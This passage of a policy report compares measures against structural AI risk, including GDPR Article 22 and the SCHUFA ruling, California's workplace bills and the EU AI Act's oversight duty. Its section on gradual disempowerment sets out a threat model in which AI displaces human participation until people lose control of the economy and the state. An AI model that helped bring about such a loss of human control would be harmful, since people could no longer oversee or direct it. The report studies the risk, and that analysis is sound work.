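# Which proposals about structural AI risk became concrete measures, and which stalled

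## What counts as a structural proposal, and what counts as success

Structural AI risk is harm that comes from the combined effect of many AI uses on institutions and incentives, rather than from one faulty or misused system. If a single bank uses software to decide loan applications, little changes outside that bank. But if most banks use similar software, most applicants lose the chance to argue their case with a loan officer, and one error can affect the whole credit market at once. This can happen even if each bank acts sensibly and within the law.

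Since the 2010s, governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed various measures that bear on this sort of harm. Some give rights to people affected by a decision. Others put duties on companies, require governments to publish lists of their algorithms, or reserve certain decisions for humans. A few are law across the European Union, while others appear only in research papers. To compare them, we must decide which proposals count as structural and what counts as success.

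### Structure, accident and misuse

In 2019 most discussion of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is a person using a system to cause harm, such as by making a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video or recording) to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Under either category, the remedy is to change one agent's behavior, by making the engineer more careful or deterring the malicious user.

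Their alternative includes a test of whether changing any one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. If the risk would stay about the same, its cause lies in the situation that all the agents face. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after a first strike. AI might make it much easier to track submarines and missiles. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system were used in it.

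Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later adopted a similar definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They describe structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They leave these risks out of their safety plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Technical work still helps a little, because regulators can only require a model to meet a standard if developers know how to train models to do so. But if Shah and colleagues are right, the place to look for progress on structural risk is mostly in law and public administration.

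The boundary between the categories is vague, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasizes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's discussion of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 illustrates the difficulty. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors and partly to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. The crash can correctly be described as either an accident or a product of competitive pressure.

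Proposals are easier to classify than incidents. Here, a proposal counts as structural if it would change the conditions under which many organisations hand decisions to AI. This includes measures whose drafters had a narrower aim. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act, describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as a response to risks inherent in AI systems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Those terms mostly describe accdental harms. But one of the requirements is human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to understand, override or stop the system, and applying that rule to every employer and lender in the EU clearly affects how much deciding people still do. Because the criterion is broad, a measure can meet it and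 achieve everything its drafters wanted, such as fewer biased rejections, yet leave the structural problem unchanged.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of where structural harm could lead. The term means the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and the wages they pay (labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century) let those workers demand goods in turn. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, this dependence ends,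 and any firm or state that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Losses of influence in one system then spread to the others, as when companies that profit from automation spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits to it. Eventually people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, possibly for good, even though no AI system rebelled and each did roughly what its owner asked.

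How much of this to believe is an open question. The argument is about mechanisms, and its nearest historical parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Even there the soldiers and officials are human. A critic can also reply that people might lose their jobs and still live well as owners of capital or recipients of public money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen and count it as disempowerment anyway, because people would have lost the ability to direct the economy towards their own ends. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs all the same. (The aristocrats did not necessarily end up poorer for it, which is rather the critic's point.)

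There is little direct evidence of structural harm so far. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that let AI agents act on outside software, describes the structural risks of such agents as "mostly theoretical" and not yet realised. This does not refute the concern, which is about a slow process that people notice late. But it is hard to show that a rule reduced a harm that has not visibly occurred, which makes countermeasures difficult to evaluate.

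Kulveit and colleagues suggest four sorts of intervention that a government or a society could take up more or less directly:

- Metrics of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make.
- Limits on AI autonomy, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions in specific domains, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets.
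- Progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, both to redistribute money to people and to subsidise human participation in key sectors.
- Cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough.

They also list longer-term aims, such as faster democratic processes and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests, but most of these still need basic research.

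Kulveit and colleagues think limits, taxes and norms will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps", because each gives up some of the value that AI could produce. The more value a rule gives up, the more a company gains by getting round it. A country that adopts such rules alone may also fall behind countries that do not. By the paper's own reasoning, a tax meant to protect people economically could also weaken them politically, because a state that lives on AI revenue needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which they describe as shifting the burden from one system to another. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

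### Why "concrete" and "stalled" are not enough

The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act has neither fully become a concrete measure nor stalled. It is binding law. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the EU published it in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). But the AI Omnibus postponed the duty, which will not apply to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, before 2 December 2027. In December 2026, an EU employer can therefore run a hiring system without human oversight and not break the Act's oversight rules.

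"Stalled" is also the wrong word, because the new date is written into the law itself. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for a further extension, since the date does not depend on when technical standards are ready. Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Because the Act's duties apply at different times, progress has to be judged for each duty rather than for the Act as a whole.

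### Five stages and the evidence for each

A scale of five stages keeps these differences in view: proposed, adopted, in application, enforced, and shown to work.

A measure counts as *proposed* once someone has published a text that specifies who would have to do what. A bill meets this test, and so does a research paper that recommends that a statistical office collect data on a specific quantity. A general appeal for more human control does not meet it, and the cultural norms that Kulveit and colleagues list hardly do.

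A proposal counts as *adopted* when a body with the power to make it binding on others has done so. The evidence is a document, such as a statute in an official journal, a directive that a ministry has issued, or a treaty that states have ratified. A bill that has not passed is still a proposal, even if it has many sponsors and legislators reintroduce it every session.

*In application* means that the duty binds somebody today. A start date alone doesn't establish this, because a rule can take effect without covering most of the systems in use. Under the amended AI Act, for example, high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date are generally not covered until their design changes significantly.

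A measure counts as *enforced* when there is evidence that an authority or court has used its powers against an identifiable party. Under the AI Omnibus, for example, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for certain AI systems, can make a company's promises legally binding, find it in breach, fine it, and add periodic penalties until it complies. The Office must publish these decisions, naming the parties and any penalties. An absence of decisions is harder to interpret, since companies may be complying or nobody may have checked.

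The last stage, *shown to work*, requires comparing how the thing a measure was meant to protect fares with and without the measure. For human oversight, that would mean evidence that overseers notice and reverse wrong outputs. A record showing that every system has an overseer would not be enough, and neither would a large total of fines. Kulveit and colleagues list the effectiveness of interventions among the things researchers do not yet know how to measure. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated that item and added that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

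The stages need not occur in order. A government department might follow a voluntary standard so well that researchers can demonstrate a benefit before anyone has enforced anything. A measure can also move backwards if a legislature repeals it. But reaching one stage does not imply reaching a later one, and assuming that it does is the usual mistake in announcements of new AI laws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a working norm requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them and political means of punishing violations, and that it may fail even with all of these.

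### Applying the stages to monitoring

A monitoring programme fits the scale less easily, because it often has no statute behind it and nobody to fine. The first three stages still apply, with small changes. A programme is proposed when someone specifies the figure to collect, and adopted when an institution with a budget or a mandate commits to collecting it. It is in application once that institution publishes results on a regular schedule.

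The study of 177,000 agent tools shows that researchers can collect data on what AI agents are able to do, and it suggests that wide adoption of tools that lower the cost of committing crimes would give early warning of new criminal capabilities. But one round of data is not enough to detect gradual disempowerment, which would happen over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests longitudinal studies and time-series forecasting as possible ways to detect it before the worst effects, and both require continued measurement.

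For monitoring, the nearest equivalent to enforcement is a consequence tied to the figures or to the duty to report them. A supervisor might have to investigate when a figure crosses a threshold, or a firm might face a penalty for refusing to report. Without such consequences, a statistical office can publish a worrying number every year and no one has to respond. Monitoring has been shown to work if its figures correctly indicated a real loss of human influence early enough for somebody to act. This test is hard to meet, partly because a successful warning may prevent the loss that would have confirmed it.

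### The cases

This report compares ten measures and proposals. Most limit what AI may decide or make its use visible, and none are cultural norms or taxes on AI revenue. The table uses three technical terms. An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire or report, completed before a system is used, that rates the system's risk and sets the required safeguards. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government body uses. Herding is when many market participants make the same trades at once, which can amplify a fall in prices.

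| Instrument | Jurisdiction | First proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual right against solely automated decisions, in the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) | European Union | 2012 |
| Human-oversight duty for high-risk systems, in the AI Act | European Union | 2021 |
| Algorithmic impact assessment for federal departments, in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Canada | 2018 |
| Impact assessments by large companies, in the Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill) | United States | 2019 |
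| Public algorithm registers | Amsterdam and Helsinki, later national governments | 2020 |
| Monitoring of AI herding by financial supervisors | International, through the Financial Stability Board | 2017 |
| Ban on nuclear launch without human control (a bill) | United States | 2023 |
| Treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control | International | 2012 |
| Court rulings reserved for human judges | National court systems | Varies by country |
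| Human-influence index, a regular measure of how much humans still determine outcomes | None so far | 2025 |

The years refer to each instrument's first public version, but some of the ideas are much older. The right in the GDPR, for instance, had a predecessor in the EU's 1995 data-protection directive.

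## Giving the affected person a right: automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that seriously affect them. The rule descends from a 1978 French law that restricted the use of computer profiles to judge people. Since then, legislators and courts have repeatedly changed how strict the rule is.

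### From a French ban to a European right

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on individuals through a single identification number. Protests led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data-protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law prohibited courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 let people find out and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

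The ban applied only to decisions that assessed behaviour, so it did not cover a computer that calculated a pension from someone's contributions. But within that scope it bound every court, ministry and company, whether or not anyone complained.

The European Commission borrowed much of the French wording when it drafted a data-protection directive in 1990. It argued in the explanatory memorandum that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence if a powerful institution looks only at their "data shadow". In a second memorandum in 1992, it added that the output of sophisticated software looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. On this reasoning, the drafters would have objected even to a perfectly accurate system if nobody could argue with it. Their aim was more clearly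 structural than that of the AI Act, whose preamble mostly describes faults in the systems themselves.

The final directive, from 1995, addressed the same concern in a weaker form. Its Article 15 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. The special rule for courts disappeared, and in some countries the ban did too. The UK, for example, let people send an organisation a written notice forbidding such decisions about them, so an organisation that received no notices could automate decisions largely as it liked.

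The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 covers more kinds of automated decision than Article 15 did, because the processing no longer has to evaluate someone's personality or conduct. The GDPR also tightened the exception for contracts. The directive let a company automate a decision in the course of a contract if it granted the person's request or offered suitable safeguards, whereas the GDPR requires the decision to be necessary for the contract. But the drafters also added an exception for explicit consent. The preamble deals more with inaccurate and discriminatory results than with people's influence over institutions.

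The GDPR still requires human involvement, but a legislature can authorise the automation of almost any decision if it provides safeguards. France itself has allowed fully automated administrative decisions under certain conditions since 2018, although it kept its rule for courts.

### How Article 22 works

The article applies only if no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. Without these requirements, a company could pay a clerk to approve whatever the screen shows and claim that the decision was not "solely" automated.

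The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of other significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and the rejection of a job applicant by recruitment software without human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

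An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception causes the most trouble because it depends on what "necessary" means. Under the strict reading in the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also work. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist, but saving some staff time would not normally justify automation.

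If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right to object. Under the second reading, an organisation could automate decisions until somebody complained. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled this in December 2023, in its first judgment on the article. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the affected person never invokes it. This brought the European rule closer to the French one of 1978.

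### A refused loan, before and after SCHUFA

That judgment concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. To see what it changed, suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank asks a credit agency for her score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The agency's software returns a low score, and a bank employee turns her down.

Before the judgment, she had nobody to hold responsible under Article 22. The bank could say that its employee had made the decision, so it was not solely automated, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number. If she asked how the agency had calculated the number, it could call the method a trade secret, and the bank could truthfully say that it did not know. In the real case, SCHUFA made both of the agency's arguments, and the data-protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act against it.

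The Court of Justice rejected this division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court reasoned that if Article 22 covered only the bank's final decision, it would leave a gap in protection, because the bank usually cannot explain a score that somebody else produced.

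After the judgment, the applicant can turn to the agency, which may produce the score only if one of the three exceptions applies. The agency also has to tell her about the logic involved and, depending on the exception, give her a way to contest the result. The contract exception fits badly because her contract would be with the bank. German law had a provision on credit scores that might count as authorisation, but the referring court doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question for the referring court to decide.

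The judgment matters for structural AI risk because one agency's score can influence thousands of lenders. A rule that applied only to each lender's last step would not address this influence, even if every lender employed conscientious staff. But "draws strongly" is vague, so a bank that adds its own income check or occasionally lets staff override the score can argue that the score no longer determines the outcome. Such changes would be an improvement at some banks but mostly paperwork at others.

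### Explanations, and the drivers' cases

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A customer wanted to know why her creditworthiness was insufficient according to an automated assessment, which had led a mobile phone company to refuse her a contract worth ten euros a month.

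The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending her a complex formula would not suffice. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

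The most developed cases on work come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In March 2021 the district court found that Ola had made an automated decision when its system deducted money from a driver's earnings. But the court rejected the claim that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically, because Uber said a team of employees had reviewed the suspected fraud.

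In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' role in the dismissals was more than a formality. The court wanted to know, for example, what qualifications the reviewers had and whether they had spoken to the drivers. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Later that year an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not given two drivers an adequate explanation.

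The drivers' cases and SCHUFA make it harder to avoid Article 22 by claiming that a decision was not "solely" automated. The Amsterdam judges looked at what the human reviewers did, and the Court of Justice looked at how much the lender relied on the score. Under either test, a decision can fall within Article 22 even if a person formally signed it off.

### Enforcement since 2018

Nobody seems to keep a regular count of how often people or authorities invoke Article 22. For a 2022 review, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, collected just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of guidance on automated decision-making. That is not many for a rule that covers hiring, lending and platform work across about thirty countries. The total also overstates the number of successful claims, because courts and regulators decided many of the cases on other grounds, such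 as transparency or the lack of a legal basis for using the data.

Data protection authorities have also fined companies over automated decisions. In 2021 the Italian authority fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million for violations that included a lack of safeguards for riders managed by its software. It fined the company another €5 million in 2024, again partly over automated decisions. The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good income and the bank would not give him a specific reason. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company about €492,000 in a similar case.

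These cases are enough for Article 22 to count as enforced. But the authorities mostly punished companies for failing to explain a decision or offer safeguards. Far fewer cases were about whether the company should have automated the decision at all, which was closer to what the drafters intended in 1990. Some organisations have presumably kept humans involved so that the article would not apply, which the case law would not show. But there is no good comparison of how much people decide with and without Article 22, so it has not been shown to work in the structural sense.

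### The UK's looser version

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 a government task force recommended deleting it, arguing that it made automated decisions burdensome and hindered useful AI. Parliament compromised in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law that June. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

A British organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions with significant effects. It can rely on nearly any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and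 lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful.

Supporters of this approach can point out that the safeguards a rejected applicant would use are still there. An applicant for a small loan may well prefer an answer in seconds, with a right of appeal, to a week's wait for a loan officer. But protection now comes mostly after the decision, and only for people who notice the decision and object to it. An organisation rarely has to justify replacing all its loan officers with software.

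### The Data Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more limited change in the Data Omnibus, its proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws. Article 22 would have listed the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would have remained, but the contract exception would have applied even where a human could have made the decision.

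At present, an organisation that relies on a contract has to show that *automating* the decision is necessary. Under this last change in the Commission's wording, it would only have to show that the *decision* is necessary. A bank always needs to decide whether to lend, so it would nearly always qualify.

The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. People can assess loan applications without computers, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary, and the contract exception covers very little. This pushes companies towards asking for explicit consent, which protects people poorly if refusing means they can't get the loan. The 1995 directive had no necessity test for contracts either, so the Commission's version would partly have restored an older compromise. It would also have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

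EDRi, a European network of digital-rights organisations, objected in its position paper *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) applied the argument to payment companies in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, arguing that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model depends on it.

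A company could make automated decisions necessary by dismissing the people who used to do the work. This seems the more serious objection from a structural point of view, because the necessity test is the main part of Article 22 that requires a company to justify using automation at all. The other safeguards help individuals challenge what the system decides about them.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first appeared to agree with the critics. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the first compromise draft had dropped the change to Article 22. But in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the Cypriot presidency restored part of the change in a compromise that several governments had asked for. The compromise kept the prohibition and the form of a right, but it put the looser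 reading of "necessary" into a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law.

The next month's draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept this approach. Under its recital 38, an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. This condition compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision.

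Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticised the Council for moving much of the Commission's wider package into recitals and guidance, which can influence interpretation but do not bind as articles do. For Article 22, relying on a recital would leave room for a court to keep a strict reading of necessity. Still, a bank's lawyers would certainly cite recital 38, and an authority with limited staff might prefer to fight a clearer case.

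The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, does not mention automated decisions among the changes to the GDPR. This is only weak evidence that the governments left Article 22 alone, since a summary could easily omit a recital. Other parts of the text changed late in the negotiations. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, a clause on using personal data for AI moved from an article to a recital in May and back to an article in September. The May draft therefore indicates what governments were willing to accept on Article 22, but does not prove their final wording.

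Another part of the Data Omnibus could affect Article 22 indirectly. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests for access to personal data if people made them for purposes other than data protection. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases and the drivers' lawsuits all involved such requests, and a driver who wants his job back arguably has another purpose. The EU's data-protection authorities recommended a narrower test, based on whether the person intends to abuse the right, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Council moved in that direction. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, its position would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Organisations should still have to answer an ordinary request from a dismissed driver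 under this test.

None of these changes is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported after the October agreement that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament is divided. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones. EU leaders had asked for a deal on all the pending simplification laws by the end of 2026. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording, and SCHUFA remains its leading interpretation.

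## What is gained and lost by recasting a structural concern as an individual right

Article 22 of the GDPR grew out of a structural concern, but it protects one person at a time against one decision. Lawmakers in California and Canada have since also turned the concern into an individual right. This makes protections much easier to enforce but narrows what anyone can complain about.

### What a right supplies

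If a country's banks replace their loan officers with software, it is unclear who could sue over the public's loss of influence. No single bank caused the change, each applicant has lost very little, and it is not obvious what a judge could order.

A right like the one in Article 22 allows an applicant rejected by a bank to go to court, where she only has to prove what happened to her. The court has familiar remedies, such as ordering the bank to explain its decision or to have a person reconsider it. Its ruling can also set a precedent, as the SCHUFA judgment did for credit agencies across the EU.

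An individual right is also easier to defend in a legislature. Few people will argue that an app should be able to fire a driver because it misread his data, but the claim that software has too much influence over working life can sound vague. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the business groups that opposed California's workplace bill in 2026 said they appreciated concerns about employers unfairly firing people solely on the basis of automated tools. They objected mainly to how much else the bill covered.

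### A million loan applications

An invented example shows the drawback. Banks receive 1,000,000 loan applications a year, and software decides all of them. It refuses 300,000, and 10% of those refusals (30,000) are mistakes. Anyone refused can ask for a human review, and the reviewers correct every mistake they see, but only 2% ask.

The reviewers therefore handle 6,000 cases. If people with good grounds to complain are no more likely to do so than anyone else, the reviewers correct 600 mistakes and 29,400 remain. Software makes the final decision in the other 994,000 cases, or 99.4% of the total. Each of those decisions may be lawful, and a regulator inspecting the review office would find nothing wrong with it.

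More complaints would reduce the mistakes but would do much less to reduce the number of decisions software makes. If all 30,000 wrongly refused applicants asked for a review and nobody else did, the banks would correct every mistake, and software would still decide 97% of applications. Even if every refused applicant complained, software would decide 70%, because people who get their loan have no reason to contest the decision. The share of decisions that a human reviews is the refusal rate multiplied by the share of refused applicants who complain. This share does not depend on the error rate, so a bank could eliminate its mistakes without giving people any more influence over its decisions.

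The effect on staffing is even larger. If an application takes an hour and an employee works 1,600 hours a year, the banks used to need 625 loan officers and now need about four reviewers. If the public later wanted humans to decide again, few people would know how to do the job.

The example leaves out precedent and deterrence. One applicant's case might reveal that the software misjudges a certain type of income, and the banks might then fix the error for everyone. This would help, but only by making the software more accurate. A strict rule might also lead banks to keep their loan officers, which would address the structural problem directly. Whether it did would depend on how much the law requires before a company may automate, and the newer laws in North America require little.

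### California's two workplace bills

California's legislature passed two versions of the "No Robo Bosses Act", both sponsored by the state's labour federation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025 and signed the second, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the new law as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is roughly right, though software may still supply the main reason for a dismissal if a person corroborates it.

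The table compares the text of SB 7 in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) with the final text of SB 947 in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that may not rest solely on software | Discipline, dismissal, closing a worker's account | Discipline, dismissal |
| If software is the main basis | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision, or the employer may not use the output |
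| Notice before use | To workers or their representatives, and to job applicants | None |
| List of all systems in use | Required | Not required |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | No limit |
| Notice after the decision | Required | Required |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once use of a system is shown |
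| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

Most of the dropped provisions would have shown how much management an employer had handed to software. SB 7 would have required notice of systems that influenced pay, schedules, promotions and work assignments, and a union could have received that notice on a worker's behalf. The surviving provisions mostly protect workers already facing dismissal or discipline. The new law is stricter for them in some ways, since an employer can no longer act on a system's output if the employer's reviewer fails to corroborate it.

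In his veto message, reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), Newsom criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also thought the limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees, and he wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding another law. But those regulations did not yet apply to automated decisions when he signed SB 947, so their results cannot have changed his mind. His stated reasons for signing were general: AI should not come at workers' expense, and the federal government had failed to act. He more likely signed because the sponsors had removed what he disliked.

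They removed more after the committee hearing in June 2026, when the bill still covered contractors and required an "independent investigation" of any dismissal based mainly on software. Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are mostly contractors, were among its registered opponents. The final version covers only employees and lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If software sets a sales target and flags an employee for missing it, the reviewer can confirm from the sales figures that she missed it and approve her dismissal without asking whether the target was reasonable.

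The ban on relying *solely* on software may also affect fewer employers than its name suggests. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. If those figures are right, the ban covers what about 12% of managers do. Another 48% already involve a person, and for them the harder question is whether they rely "primarily" on the software. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily".

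California also weakened the main advantage of an individual right, which is that it gives someone the power to bring a claim. Amendments removed workers' right to sue from both bills. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that a late amendment also authorised the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it. Public prosecutors can also enforce it, and employees may try to sue under a separate California statute that lets them collect penalties for labour-law violations. The Commissioner's office estimated that SB 7 would cost about $570,000 a year after the first year, assuming no more than a few dozen complaints. California has nearly 17 million employees, so that would be two or three complaints per million. Legislative analysts thought the estimate was probably too low, but even a hundred times as many complaints would involve very few workers.

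A companion law, SB 951, takes a more collective approach. It requires employers that replace workers with AI or other automation to identify the jobs and the technology in the notice that California already requires before mass layoffs. The state will publish summaries of the notices and quarterly reports on such layoffs, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*. The law doesn't entitle anyone to keep their job, but the reports will show something about the overall scale of these layoffs that no individual complaint could. Its passage suggests that legislators will accept rules about aggregate effects if those rules extend paperwork that companies already do.

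### Opting out and appealing under California's privacy rules

The privacy regulations that Newsom mentioned come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people must notify them and, in principle, let them opt out. The notice must describe the alternative for people who opt out, such as a wholly human process, according to *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

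An opt-out protects human decision-making better than an appeal, because a business has to keep people who can decide cases from the beginning. If 5% of the million loan applicants opted out, the banks would need about 31 loan officers. But a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* explains. Most businesses will presumably choose the appeal because it is cheaper.

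The regulations also exempt decisions with enough human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. This resembles the European test for meaningful involvement. Earlier drafts also covered some technology that only helped a human decide.

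CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. It objected partly on the legal ground that the agency was using a limited privacy statute to create "broad AI regulation". Whether or not that objection was right in California, the individual approach carries a general risk. If a legislature justifies a rule by a person's interest in her own data, the regulator may lack the power to address collective effects.

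The agency kept one tool that goes beyond individual complaints. Businesses whose data use poses significant privacy risks must assess those risks and send the agency a summary by April 2028. The agency could use the summaries to look for patterns across companies, but they cover privacy and may reveal little about who makes decisions.

### What survived in Canada's Bill C-36

Canada's federal government first tried to regulate AI and privacy together in Bill C-27 of 2022, which would have reformed privacy law and put duties on organisations that design or deploy "high-impact" AI systems. The AI provisions were the most contested part, according to *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), and the bill died before the 2025 election.

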